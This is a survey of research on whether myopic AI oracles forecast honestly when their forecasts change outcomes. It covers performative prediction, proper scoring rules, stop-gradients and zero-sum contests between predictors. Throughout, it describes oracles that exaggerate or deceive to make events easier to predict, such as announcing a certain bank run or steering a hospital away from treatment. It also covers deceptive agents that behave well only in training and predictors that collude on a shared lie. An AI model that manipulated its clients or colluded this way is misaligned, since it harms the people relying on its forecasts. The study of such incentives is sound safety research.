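*Open Problems with Myopia* separates the reward that training gives an agent from the "utility" the agent internally tries to maximize. The experimenter can cut off the reward at the end of each question, but the utility is whatever training happened to produce. According to the post, nobody had yet defined precisely what it means for an agent's reasoning to be myopic.

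Researchers wanted a definition of myopia that would rule out deception. A deceptive agent behaves well during training, apparently giving up something now so that it can pursue other goals later. An agent that cares only about the present should have no reason to do this. But according to *Open Problems with Myopia*, time-limited myopia fails to rule out deception in several ways.

Checking an existing system is hard for a related reason, which Hubinger had already explained in the discussion below *Contest*. He imagined one oracle that cares only about its own reward and another that cares equally about its copies' rewards. Testing their behaviour on the training questions would hardly distinguish them. Wei Dai supposed that overseers would have to look inside each model and penalize any unintended goals, but he wasn't sure how to do this when the overseers weren't very smart.

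The two-question example shows how a behavioural test can mislead. Suppose an oracle gives the next question a weight of 0.2. In the test, it can honestly report 0.7 and then be asked about a 50% event, or exaggerate to 0.9 and then be asked about a 90% event. Its weighted penalty is 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.26 if it is honest and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.268 if it lies, so it reports 0.7 and passes. If real users would instead follow the lie with a question about a 99% event, its penalty for lying falls to 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.252, and it reports 0.9. The test shows only that the oracle's weight on the next question is below 0.25, and testers would need to offer a stronger incentive to lie to detect smaller weights.

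## Proofs that proper scoring fails when forecasts change outcomes, 2020 to 2023

Even if testers could show that an oracle gives no weight to the next question, it would still put the chance of a rise in the share price at 0.9 instead of 0.7, although either forecast would match the actual chance once the oracle had given it.

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers proved that when a forecast affects its own outcome, the report with the best expected score is usually not honest in this sense, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper and only one honest report exists. A myopic oracle therefore cannot be relied on to be honest.

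### Optimal and stable predictions

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for describing forecasts that change outcomes. They wrote about machine learning in general, where a company that acts on a model's predictions changes the data it collects next. Companies usually respond by retraining the model on the new data, which changes the data again. They asked where this process ends.

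Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people act on the model's predictions, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a piece of data $Z$. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about, taking those data as given:

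$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The stable model satisfies the condition that Fallenstein wrote down for the tennis predictions about six years earlier. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, nobody can use the data that a stable model induces to show that the model isn't optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point added to the forecast. If the forecaster keeps replacing the forecast with the chance it produced, the forecast goes from 50% to 60%, 62.5% and 63.1%, and settles at 63.3%. This forecast is stable because it matches the chance it produces. The optimal forecast, which has the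 lowest expected squared error, is 70%, even though it raises the chance of heads to only 65%. Its expected error is 0.2300, compared with 0.2322 for the stable forecast, because a coin with a 65% chance of heads is slightly easier to predict.

They proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to every optimal one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the condition on the data often fails in practice, because people act when a prediction crosses a threshold, as the government did in the Covid example.

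People consulting an oracle have reason to prefer the stable model, even though a company that only wants a low loss should prefer the optimal one. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probability that results from announcing it. The stable forecasts are therefore the honest ones, while the optimal forecast of 70% is inaccurate and manipulative.

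Myopia doesn't remove the gap between them. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is used, so today's forecast can't make tomorrow's task easier. The optimal forecast's whole advantage comes from the current coin toss.

### Chan's model of a forecast that pulls the outcome towards it

In 2022 Chan applied this idea to scoring rules for yes-or-no events. In his "drift" model, an event has a baseline probability $b$, and a report $r$ pulls the true chance towards itself:

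$$q(r) = a\,r + (1-a)\,b.$$

The number $a$, between 0 and 1, measures the forecaster's influence. Unless $a$ is 1, the only honest report is $r = b$. (Chan's forecaster also faces an expected cost from audits, which is zero in the examples here.)

For $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, the table splits the expected Brier score into the penalty for misreporting, $(r-q)^2$, and the uncertainty of the event, $q(1-q)$.

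| Report | True chance after the report | Cost of misreporting | Uncertainty of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Under the strictly proper rule in this example, the forecaster scores best by announcing that the event is certain, even though she knows that it will then have a 20% chance of not happening.

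With less influence she exaggerates less. If $a$ is 0.25 and she exaggerates by $e$, her expected penalty is

$$0.24 - 0.05e + 0.5e^2,$$

so she does best with $e = 0.05$ and reports 0.65. The formula also explains why she never reports exactly 0.6. A strictly proper rule makes the cost of a small misreport very small, because it grows with the square of $e$, while the gain from a more predictable event grows in proportion to $e$ itself. For a small enough exaggeration, the gain is always larger.

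Chan proved that under every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, the forecaster can improve on an honest report by changing it slightly, unless the baseline (the chance before the forecast has any effect) is 0, 1 or one half. The best report can be an understatement as well as an exaggeration. In his "reversion" model, a confident forecast pulls the true chance towards one half, as when an election favourite's supporters stay at home. If the favourite's baseline is 80%, the only forecast that matches the resulting chance is about 73%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by saying 68%, which leaves the favourite with a 76% chance. She understates the favourite's chance because a more confident forecast would make the race harder to call.

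Chan also numerically compared three strictly proper rules, the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. In the reversion model, the logarithmic score led to less honest reports than the other two. In the drift model, none was best for every baseline. A client who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast therefore has little basis for choosing among them.

### Why the best report is almost never honest

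Chan's proofs cover two kinds of influence, while a 2023 paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson allows any relationship between the report and the outcome. In their model, the expert knows how each possible report would change the probabilities, but the client doesn't. The expert chooses the report with the best expected score. It makes only one forecast, so it is perfectly myopic.

They knew of no earlier work on whether an oracle would have an incentive to report a fixed point. Fallenstein's tennis example had shown that an oracle could have a reason not to report one, but a different scoring rule might have avoided the problem.

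Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest report scores best when the forecast can change the outcome. For any such rule and any report $p^*$ that gives every outcome some chance, they construct a world in which $p^*$ is the only fixed point, and so the only honest report, but another report scores better.

The proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. The expert's expected score for a forecast is then the height of the rule's convex curve $G$ at that point. Because $G$ is strictly convex, it isn't constant, so it is higher at some point than at $p^*$, and the expert prefers to forecast that point. The proof then changes the world slightly, so that the outcome moves almost all the way to the forecast but falls a little short, in the direction of $p^*$. Now only $p^*$ comes exactly true, but if the change is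 small enough, the expert still prefers the other forecast because the expected scores have barely changed.

This altered world is Chan's drift model with $a$ close to 1. For the Brier score with $p^* = 0.6$, a report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of $0.33 - 0.24a$. This is lower than the honest report's expected penalty of 0.24 whenever $a$ is above 0.375, so in this case misreporting can score better even when the world is not very close to one in which every forecast comes true.

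A critic could reply that the client would have to be unlucky to meet such a world. For two outcomes, a short calculation answers this. If $q(r)$ is the true chance after report $r$, the tangent construction gives an expected score of

$$G(r) + G'(r)\,\big(q(r)-r\big).$$

At the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero. Differentiating and rearranging gives

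$$r - q(r) = \frac{q'(r)\,G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if $q'(r)$ is zero, so that a small change in the report has no effect on the event, or if $G'(r)$ is zero, which happens at one forecast at most (one half, for the Brier score). The best report would fall on such a point only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues showed, for any number of outcomes, that if the relationship between report and outcome is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best report is honest is zero.

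The theorem excludes forecasts that assign zero probability to some outcome. For instance, if every forecast came true, an oracle scored with the Brier rule could honestly forecast that an event is certain, even though that may be the most manipulative forecast available.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

The equation also limits the error. Suppose moving the report by one percentage point never moves the true chance by more than $L$ points. For the Brier score, $G'/G''$ is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the error is at most $L/2$. For the logarithmic score, the error is at most about $0.22L$. If $L$ is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and dividing these limits by $1-L$ gives an upper limit on the distance between the best report and the fixed point.

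| Influence $L$ | Largest error, Brier score | Largest error, logarithmic score | Greatest distance from the fixed point, Brier | Greatest distance from the fixed point, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 2.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.25 | 12.5 points | 5.6 points | 16.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 11.2 points | 50 points | 22.4 points |

When an oracle has little influence, these limits let the client trust its forecast to within a few points without knowing exactly how people will react to it.

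When a forecast strongly influences the outcome, it can be almost accurate and still be far from the only honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues graph an example in which any forecast of 80% or more gives the event an 80% chance, and each point below 80% lowers that chance by 0.97 points. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 80%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. Forecasting 0% instead lowers the chance to 2.4% and the expected penalty to 0.024. The oracle all but prevents the event, yet someone who checked its record afterwards would find excellent forecasts, because the forecast is off by only 2.4 points.

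### Choosing a better rule

The error depends on $G'/G''$, so a client could look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that such rules exist for two outcomes. If $G(r) = e^{Kr}/K$, the ratio is $1/K$, and the error can't exceed $L/K$. A client who knows that $L$ is at most 0.5 can limit the error to at most one percentage point by setting $K = 50$.

But the stakes then vary enormously with the expert's belief. With $K = 50$, a misreport that costs her a cent when her belief is 50% would cost about $42 at two thirds and almost $5 million at 90%. A model trained with this rule might learn to forecast well only when probabilities are high. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule, exponential or not, that guarantees a small error for a given amount of influence must reward honesty far more at some probabilities than at others, and that this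 disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as the client likes. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and $G$ gives each point a height, forming a surface. The expert's score comes from the plane that touches this surface at her report. That plane is level along the direction of the contour line through the report, so a gap between the report and the true probabilities in that direction barely lowers her score. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a world in which the further she misreports in that direction, the higher the true probabilities move on the surface, so she gains by misreporting. She can't do this with only two outcomes, because a single probability can only go up or down.

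When influence is small, the proof shows only that no scoring rule can prevent an error of about $0.013L$. For an $L$ of 0.1, this is around a tenth of a percentage point, which few clients would notice. The true minimum may be larger, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary multi-outcome forecasts must be badly wrong.

The simulations give a better idea of typical errors. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues used Chan's drift model with the Brier score and tried every combination of influence and fixed point. Up to an influence of 0.5, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit. For example, with an influence of 0.25 and a fixed point of 83%, the best-scoring report is 100%, which makes the true chance 87.5%. Above 0.5, the errors shrank again because the outcome follows the forecast more closely and no forecast can exceed 100%.

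The simulation for five outcomes used 1,000 random linear relationships between forecast and outcome, of which 52 were abandoned because they took longer than two minutes to solve. In the other 948, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of these errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 from the fixed point. Errors tended to be larger when the oracle had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and, more strongly, when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41).

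These averages depend on how the experimenters generated the worlds. Choosing the relationships at random lets a forecast strongly influence what happens, probably much more than most real forecasts do. The simulations do show that large errors don't require a specially constructed example.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

Simon's argument guarantees at least one honest forecast when the response has no jumps, but there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and the chance of a run becomes

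$$q(r) = r - 1.5\,(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true.

| Forecast of a run | True chance after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Among the honest forecasts, the AI prefers either 10% or 90% to 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecast that lies between others is never the best of them. Forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same Brier score, although a likely bank run is much worse for depositors. A report of 100% scores best of all, so an AI that cares only about its score on this one question would announce that a run is certain and make one almost certain, when it could have truthfully said 10%.

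The exponential rule would keep the forecast close to an honest one, but it would lead to a forecast of 90%, because its $G$ rises with the probability of a run. A mirror-image rule would lead to 10%. The client can pick the better rule here because he knows he doesn't want a run. With more complicated questions, he would have to decide in advance which outcomes are good.

An AI that looked for a stable forecast would have no preference between 10% and 90%, and which one it reached would depend on where it started. If the newspaper keeps publishing whatever chance its last forecast produced, the forecast falls to 10% if it starts at 50% and rises to 90% if it starts at 70%. This seems safer, since nothing is steering towards a run, but what happens to the bank still depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

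*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a 2023 post by two of the same researchers, Hudson and Treutlein, asks which of these forecasters training would produce. It considers an oracle trained on historical data, where its predictions never affected the outcomes. An oracle that reports its beliefs and an oracle that maximizes its expected score give the same answers on such data, so the training doesn't determine which one results. They differ only once people start to act on the forecasts. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate once announced, the score-maximizer chooses 80%, because an event with that probability is easier to predict, while the truthful reporter has no preference.

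Hudson and Treutlein give one reason to expect a truthful oracle rather than one that maximizes its score. Both kinds must work out the probabilities, but the score-maximizer must also calculate which report would score best. This extra step never changes the answer during training, and training tends to favour simpler procedures. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, and it would be weaker if developers kept training the oracle on outcomes it had influenced.

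They also suggest that self-fulfilling forecasts will tend to look good to the people who hear them. If a forecast says that somebody will do something and regret it, that person can choose not to do it, and the forecast fails. But they note an exception when acting on bad news makes sense for each person individually, such as selling shares when the oracle predicts a falling market. Similarly, each depositor who believes a forecast of a bank run has good reason to withdraw, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

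### What kind of myopia an oracle needs

Hudson and Treutlein concluded that myopia is "quite likely necessary" for a safe oracle and "may be close to sufficient", though whether it is sufficient depends on how dangerous it is for an oracle to optimize for fixed points.

The claim concerns episodic myopia, in which the oracle ignores its effects on other predictions. Every forecaster in the theorems is myopic in this sense because it makes only one prediction. The newspaper's AI is also episodically myopic. Episodic myopia is therefore not enough to ensure honesty, and the claim depends mostly on its proviso. The proviso is too narrow, because it concerns an oracle that chooses among fixed points, and the highest-scoring report is usually not a fixed point.

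The claim is more reasonable for questions on which the oracle has little influence. With an $L$ of 0.1, a myopic oracle under the Brier score stays within 5.6 points of the honest answer. Many questions are probably like this, but the client has to know which ones, and people are most likely to act on the forecasts they consider important.

The theorems don't show whether myopia is necessary, because they don't model later questions. The evidence that it is necessary comes from cases like the earlier two-question example. Hudson and Treutlein add that a non-myopic oracle's preferences depend on how it adds up its scores. An oracle that maximizes total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes total error does best if people stop asking questions.

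Shortening the oracle's horizon doesn't help either. Hudson and Treutlein considered an oracle whose objective covers only a short period ahead. If the objective includes how its unresolved forecasts look at the end of that period, the oracle can immediately make them look better through what it says. If the objective includes only forecasts that resolve within the period, the oracle has no incentive to answer longer-range questions well.

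Consequence-blindness also covers a report's effect on the current outcome, so it would rule out the false report of a bank run. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* proposes something close to this, training that holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the report. A consequence-blind oracle may still have to forecast a world that contains its own forecast. If it models a copy of itself, which models another copy, it may reach a fixed point that nobody chose. It could avoid the regress by assuming that people will hear from a simpler oracle instead, but then it would be forecasting a slightly different world.

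Armstrong's erasures keep an oracle from accounting for the effects of its own answer, but not necessarily for the effects of other oracles' answers. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will read its own forecast, but takes into account that people will read the other's.

If one oracle forecasts the company's baseline profit of 6 and people read the forecast, the company earns 7.8, so the other oracle forecasts 7.8. The first oracle then has reason to forecast 8.88, and the forecasts climb until both reach 10.5. The oracles arrive at this self-fulfilling forecast, which the erasures were meant to prevent, even though each is myopic and cannot affect the profit when its own answer is erased.

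## Attempts to restore honest incentives, 2020 to 2026

Given the 2023 theorems, a designer is unlikely to make an oracle honest just by picking a better proper scoring rule. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers instead tried changing what the client pays for, how developers train the forecaster, which question the client asks, and how many forecasters compete. Each approach still relies on some of the older conditions.

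### Shares in the client's project

In 2020 Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, considered a firm that asks an expert what to do, follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the forecast and the result. If the firm pays only for accuracy, the expert does best by recommending the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Suppose the best action leaves ten outcomes equally likely, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

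They proved that every proper rule for this situation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. In McCarthy's hay field example, when rain has a 70% chance, waiting earns 40 on average and cutting earns 30. Suppose the farmer sells the weatherman shares that each pay one cent per unit the field earns. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. If the weatherman recommends waiting, he buys 40 shares for 820 cents and expects to get back 1,600, a profit of 780. If he recommends cutting, he buys only 30 shares and expects a profit of 435. He therefore recommends waiting, and the farmer can infer the field's expected earnings from the number of shares he buys. If the weatherman can buy very small fractions of a share at a smoothly rising price, his profit is proportional to Savage's $2Fo - o^2$.

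This arrangement deliberately drops the no-stake condition. The expert can still influence the outcome but has a reason to do so in the client's favour. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, the 2014 article by Chen and coauthors, had already shown that, for a broad class of preferences, a client can get a single expert to recommend the action the client likes best.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the client can strictly reward the expert for honestly reporting the expected value of the recommended action, but not for honestly reporting anything else about its possible results. An expert who expects the recommended project to earn 50 has no strict incentive to reveal whether it will certainly earn 50 or is equally likely to earn 0 or 100. Any bonus for reporting this correctly could lead the expert to recommend a more predictable project instead.

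The client must also be able to assign a number to how good each outcome is. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes the client's preferences or ability to report them. This objection is serious for an oracle because an AI rewarded for its client's reported satisfaction has a reason to manipulate the reports, and because designers began rewarding accuracy to avoid having to specify which consequences are good.

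### Fines for misreporting

Chan added audits to the model in which a forecast moves the outcome towards itself. A company that misreports a key figure may have to hand over its internal documents, so an expert might expect a larger fine for a larger misreport.

In one earlier case the event had a baseline probability of 60%, and the Brier score led the forecaster to report 65%. Suppose the expected fine for exaggerating by $e$ is $Ke^2$. The best exaggeration is then

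$$e = \frac{0.05}{1+2K}.$$

With $K=1$ she reports about 61.7%, and with $K=10$ about 60.2%. No finite fine brings her report down to 60%, because as the exaggeration gets smaller, the fine shrinks faster than the gain from making the event more predictable.

Chan proposes that the client stop scoring the forecast and pay a fixed salary instead. The forecaster can then affect only the fine, which she avoids by reporting the baseline. This removes the reward for making events predictable, but it assumes that an auditor can tell how far the report was from the right probability. A client with such an auditor would hardly need a forecaster. A fixed salary also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about the event, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

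The baseline also may not be the forecast people want. In the election model, a favourite with an 80% baseline has only about a 69% chance once somebody publishes a forecast of 80%. An audit that enforces the baseline therefore produces an answer that is right only if nobody reads it, as Armstrong's counterfactual oracle does.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

A stop-gradient is an instruction that tells machine-learning software to treat some quantity as a constant while it works out how to adjust a network. Treutlein and Hudson suggested in 2023 applying it to the outcome. If $q(r)$ is the true chance after report $r$, and $G$ is the convex function behind the scoring rule, the expected score changes with the report at the rate

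$$G''(r)\,\big(q(r)-r\big) + G'(r)\,q'(r).$$

The term with $q(r)-r$ pushes the report towards the event's true probability. The other term rewards reports that make the event more predictable, and the stop-gradient removes that term.

Under the Brier score, with a baseline of 60% and a forecast $r$ that moves the outcome's probability halfway from the baseline towards $r$, the full expression equals 0.1 at every forecast, so training pushes the forecast up to 100%. Without the second term, the expression is $0.6 - r$, and the forecast settles at 60%, which is the only honest forecast.

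Oesterheld and colleagues found that several other procedures have the same effect because they also hold the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast. These include repeated retraining and a prediction market in which each trader has little weight. The market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point.

None of this restores the independence condition. The forecast still changes the event, but training no longer rewards the network for changing it. Sometimes training also has no fixed point. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecast is below the threshold, the true risk is 90%, so training raises the forecast. Once the forecast passes 70%, these patients get extra care, their risk falls to 20%, and training lowers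 the forecast.

A forecaster that maximized its expected score would report exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the patients would not get extra care. Its expected Brier penalty would then be 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that leads to extra care.

Hudson also lists ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if developers never train it to. It might learn to search for the report with the best expected score. Commercial competition might favour such models, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. The stop-gradient affects only one of the ways training shapes a model, so a designer who relies on it has to assume that the others don't matter.

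### A forecast for each possible action

The hospital could instead ask for separate forecasts of the patient's risk of death with and without extra care. The honest answers are 20% and 90%, and neither changes when the doctors read it.

This works only if the forecast affects the patient's survival solely through the decision about care. In 2025, Boeken and colleagues used causal diagrams to state this condition precisely. If we know only the diagram, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the conditions named in the question block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If nurses also give up sooner on patients with bad forecasts, the forecast for extra care is again partly self-fulfilling, and the hospital has to include the nurses' behaviour in its question.

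A question can also be too coarse. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. The forecaster may get her to order something cheap by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal.

Conditional questions restore the independence condition for each answer, but they let the forecaster influence which answer the client scores, the problem Othman and Sandholm found in 2010. If the forecaster honestly says 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the patient gets extra care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it instead says 95% with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital withholds the care, so the false 95% forecast is never tested. The 90% forecast is correct, and its expected penalty is only 0.09.

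### Two predictors in a zero-sum contest

Hudson's joint scoring rules, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, remove this incentive by adding a second predictor. Let $s$ be an ordinary strictly proper score that treats all outcomes alike. If the client takes action $a$, predictor 1 receives

$$s(\text{own forecast for } a) - s(\text{rival's forecast for } a),$$

and predictor 2 receives the same amount with the sign reversed. If the hospital chooses an action whose results are easy to predict, both predictors score better and the improvement cancels.

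The client also needs a way to choose an action when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, the client believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this rule to the hospital. Predictor 1's score is its rival's expected Brier penalty minus its own.

| Reports | Hospital's choice | Predictor 1's penalty | Predictor 2's penalty | Predictor 1's score |
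|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: 20% with care, 90% without | Care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Both say 95% with care, 90% without | No care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 is honest, 2 says 95% with care | Care | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1 says 10% without care, 2 is honest | No care | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.64 |

A single forecaster gained 0.07 by lying to talk the hospital out of treatment. When two predictors both tell that lie, neither gains anything, and either could gain 0.56 by telling the truth. If both are honest, neither can gain by lying. The hospital ignores a predictor that disparages the treatment, because it believes the rival, and a predictor that exaggerates the patient's chances without treatment loses heavily.

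The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose both predictors know the true probabilities. Either could guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other's report, so in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, both must expect a score of zero. If one predictor made an inferior action look better than the best one, the client would take it, and the other predictor could gain by reporting honestly on that action, because the exaggeration would keep the client's choice the same. If one predictor made the best action look worse than it is, the other could gain by describing it correctly and getting it chosen. So in equilibrium the client takes the best action, and both predictors are honest about it.

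The incentive for honesty is weaker for actions that the client won't take. The predictors have no reason to lie about them, but no strict reason to tell the truth. If both misreport by too much, however, one can gain by changing its claim. Suppose treatment A succeeds 80% of the time and treatment B 70%, and both predictors claim that B succeeds only 10% of the time. If one of them raised its claim for B to 81%, the client would choose B, and the squared misreport would be about 0.01 for that predictor and 0.36 for its rival. To rule this out, claims about B have to stay between 60% and 80%.

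A client who wants strict honesty from the predictors about every action can commit to testing any action on which they disagree. Hudson warns that this rule is fragile, because a tiny error by one predictor can send the client to an arbitrary action. Randomizing is safer, and with two predictors the client can limit it to actions he would find acceptable if he knew the truth. Chen and colleagues' method required him to give every action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones.

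Hudson also proved that, among rules that don't build in a preference for some outcomes, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve these results, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. A client with a long list of actions can split it in half, ask what would happen if he chose from each half, and repeat with the half he prefers, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

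### Training against a copy

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated client had random preferences and usually took the action with the best forecast. Hudson deliberately let the predictor learn from its effect on the client's choice, so ordinary training rewarded manipulation.

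The experiment compared this ordinary training with two versions of the contest. In the "exact" version, a model competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the model produced two slightly different predictions, which competed against each other.

With ordinary training, the model became the most accurate about the action the client took, because it had steered the client towards something predictable. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's satisfaction levelled off early. In both contests, these two measures kept rising, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

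A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Here the exact contest did about as well as training that simply ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. The algebra explains why. If $D_a$ is the probability that the client takes action $a$, the model's expected score is

$$\sum_a D_a\,\big[s(\text{model's forecast for } a) - s(\text{copy's forecast for } a)\big].$$

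Since the two forecasts are identical, the bracket is zero, and a predictor gains nothing by changing $D_a$. This leaves only the incentive to be accurate, as a stop-gradient does. Competition between slightly different predictions removed more of the manipulation, and removed it faster, than ignoring the influence did. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate predictor gains when the client tests the disputed action.

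The results held when the client averaged the forecasts, when the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score, and when the models first trained on historical data. But the simulation is small, and its predictors cannot plan or do anything except predict. It shows that the contest changes what training rewards, but not how a capable model with its own goals would behave.

### Collusion, unequal knowledge and later questions

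Two predictors can't both gain points by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. But the second row of the table shows that they can agree on a lie without losing points. If both had some other reason to want the patient untreated, each would only have to forgo the 0.56 points it could gain by betraying the other. Training might break up such agreements, since it reinforces whichever predictor defects. This is plausible for collusion that happens often during training, but less reassuring for predictors that collude only on rare, important occasions.

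The contest can also fail when a model competes against an identical copy. If the model predicts that its copy will always make the same report, its expected score is zero whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to be honest. The proof assumes that each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed, much as Fallenstein needed the machine on the Moon to treat the tennis results as fixed.

Unequal knowledge is a more immediate problem. A rival that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always gets a Brier penalty of 0.25, and subtracting that constant leaves the better predictor with the same incentives as the ordinary Brier score. Mistakes about one action are just as harmful, because a predictor can exploit a rival's honest mistake in the same way it would punish a deliberate lie. Suppose the weaker predictor believes that treatment B succeeds 10% of the time, when the truth is 70%.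 The stronger one can claim 81%, get B chosen over the better treatment A, and win 0.35 points on average.

Hudson identifies this assumption of shared knowledge as the main gap in the theory, but considers it less worrying when both predictors come from the same model. The contest between slightly different predictions supports that view, at least for small differences. The assumption would be unreliable for two rival companies' oracles with different data.

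The contest also helps with later questions. An oracle that exaggerates today's chance of rain from 70% to 90% loses 0.04 points against an honest rival. If the exaggeration makes tomorrow's question easier, it helps both equally, so a predictor that counts tomorrow's score has nothing to gain. This comes close to making myopia unnecessary, but again only for predictors that have the same information. A predictor that could mislead its rival today and profit from the rival's mistakes tomorrow would be in Ann's position in the prediction market. A predictor that has a goal other than its score, or can act on the world directly, may still try to change events so that its own forecast wins.

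A simpler scheme with two experts works even if they know different things. The client pays one expert in shares to recommend an action and scores the other on a forecast of what that action will do. The client must put a value on the result, whereas joint scoring only requires comparing forecasts. Comparing forecasts may not be easier, though, since a forecast covering thousands of possible outcomes may be harder to judge than the single outcome that occurs.

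### Removing the reward for easy questions

Boeken and colleagues considered a single forecaster and asked which scoring rules can make its conditional forecasts honest. They distinguish forecasts for actions that might be taken, given the forecaster's report, from forecasts for actions that certainly won't be taken. In the hospital example, the dishonest forecaster correctly predicted the patient's outcome without care and was wrong only about the outcome with care, which nobody tried.

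A forecaster can even score better by giving a false forecast for the action the client takes. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another 25%, and the client reacts to forecasts in an odd way. He takes the 50% action after any report near the truth, but takes the 25% action after a report of 40% for both. Boeken and colleagues calculate that the Brier score, written as a reward, averages −0.25 for the truth and −0.21 for the false report. In a version where the client follows this pattern only five times in six, the false report still scores better, averaging −0.22 compared with −0.24 for the truth.

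They proved that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this for every way a client might react. In the April 2026 talk *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken traced the problem to the fact that some events are easier to forecast than others. Few clients would react as perversely as this one, so the theorem is mainly a warning to designers who don't know how people will respond.

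If the client is known to take whichever action looks best for him, Boeken and colleagues can go a little further than Oesterheld and Conitzer. They reward the forecaster with the client's utility plus a small bonus for accuracy. The client must know that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount $\Delta$, and he must keep the bonus below $\Delta$. The forecaster then can't gain by steering him toward a worse but more predictable action, and the bonus gives her a strict reason to report the full forecast for the action taken. The method fails if two actions may be almost equally good, because no bonus is then sure to be smaller than the difference between them.

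Their other solution removes the uncertainty term, $p(1-p)$, from the expected Brier penalty. The client doesn't know $p$, so Boeken and colleagues estimate the term from repeated outcomes. With two occasions, their formula reduces to

$$(r-x_1)(r-x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the event occurred on that occasion and 0 if not. If the occasions are independent and the event has probability $p$ on each, the expected value of this product is exactly $(r-p)^2$.

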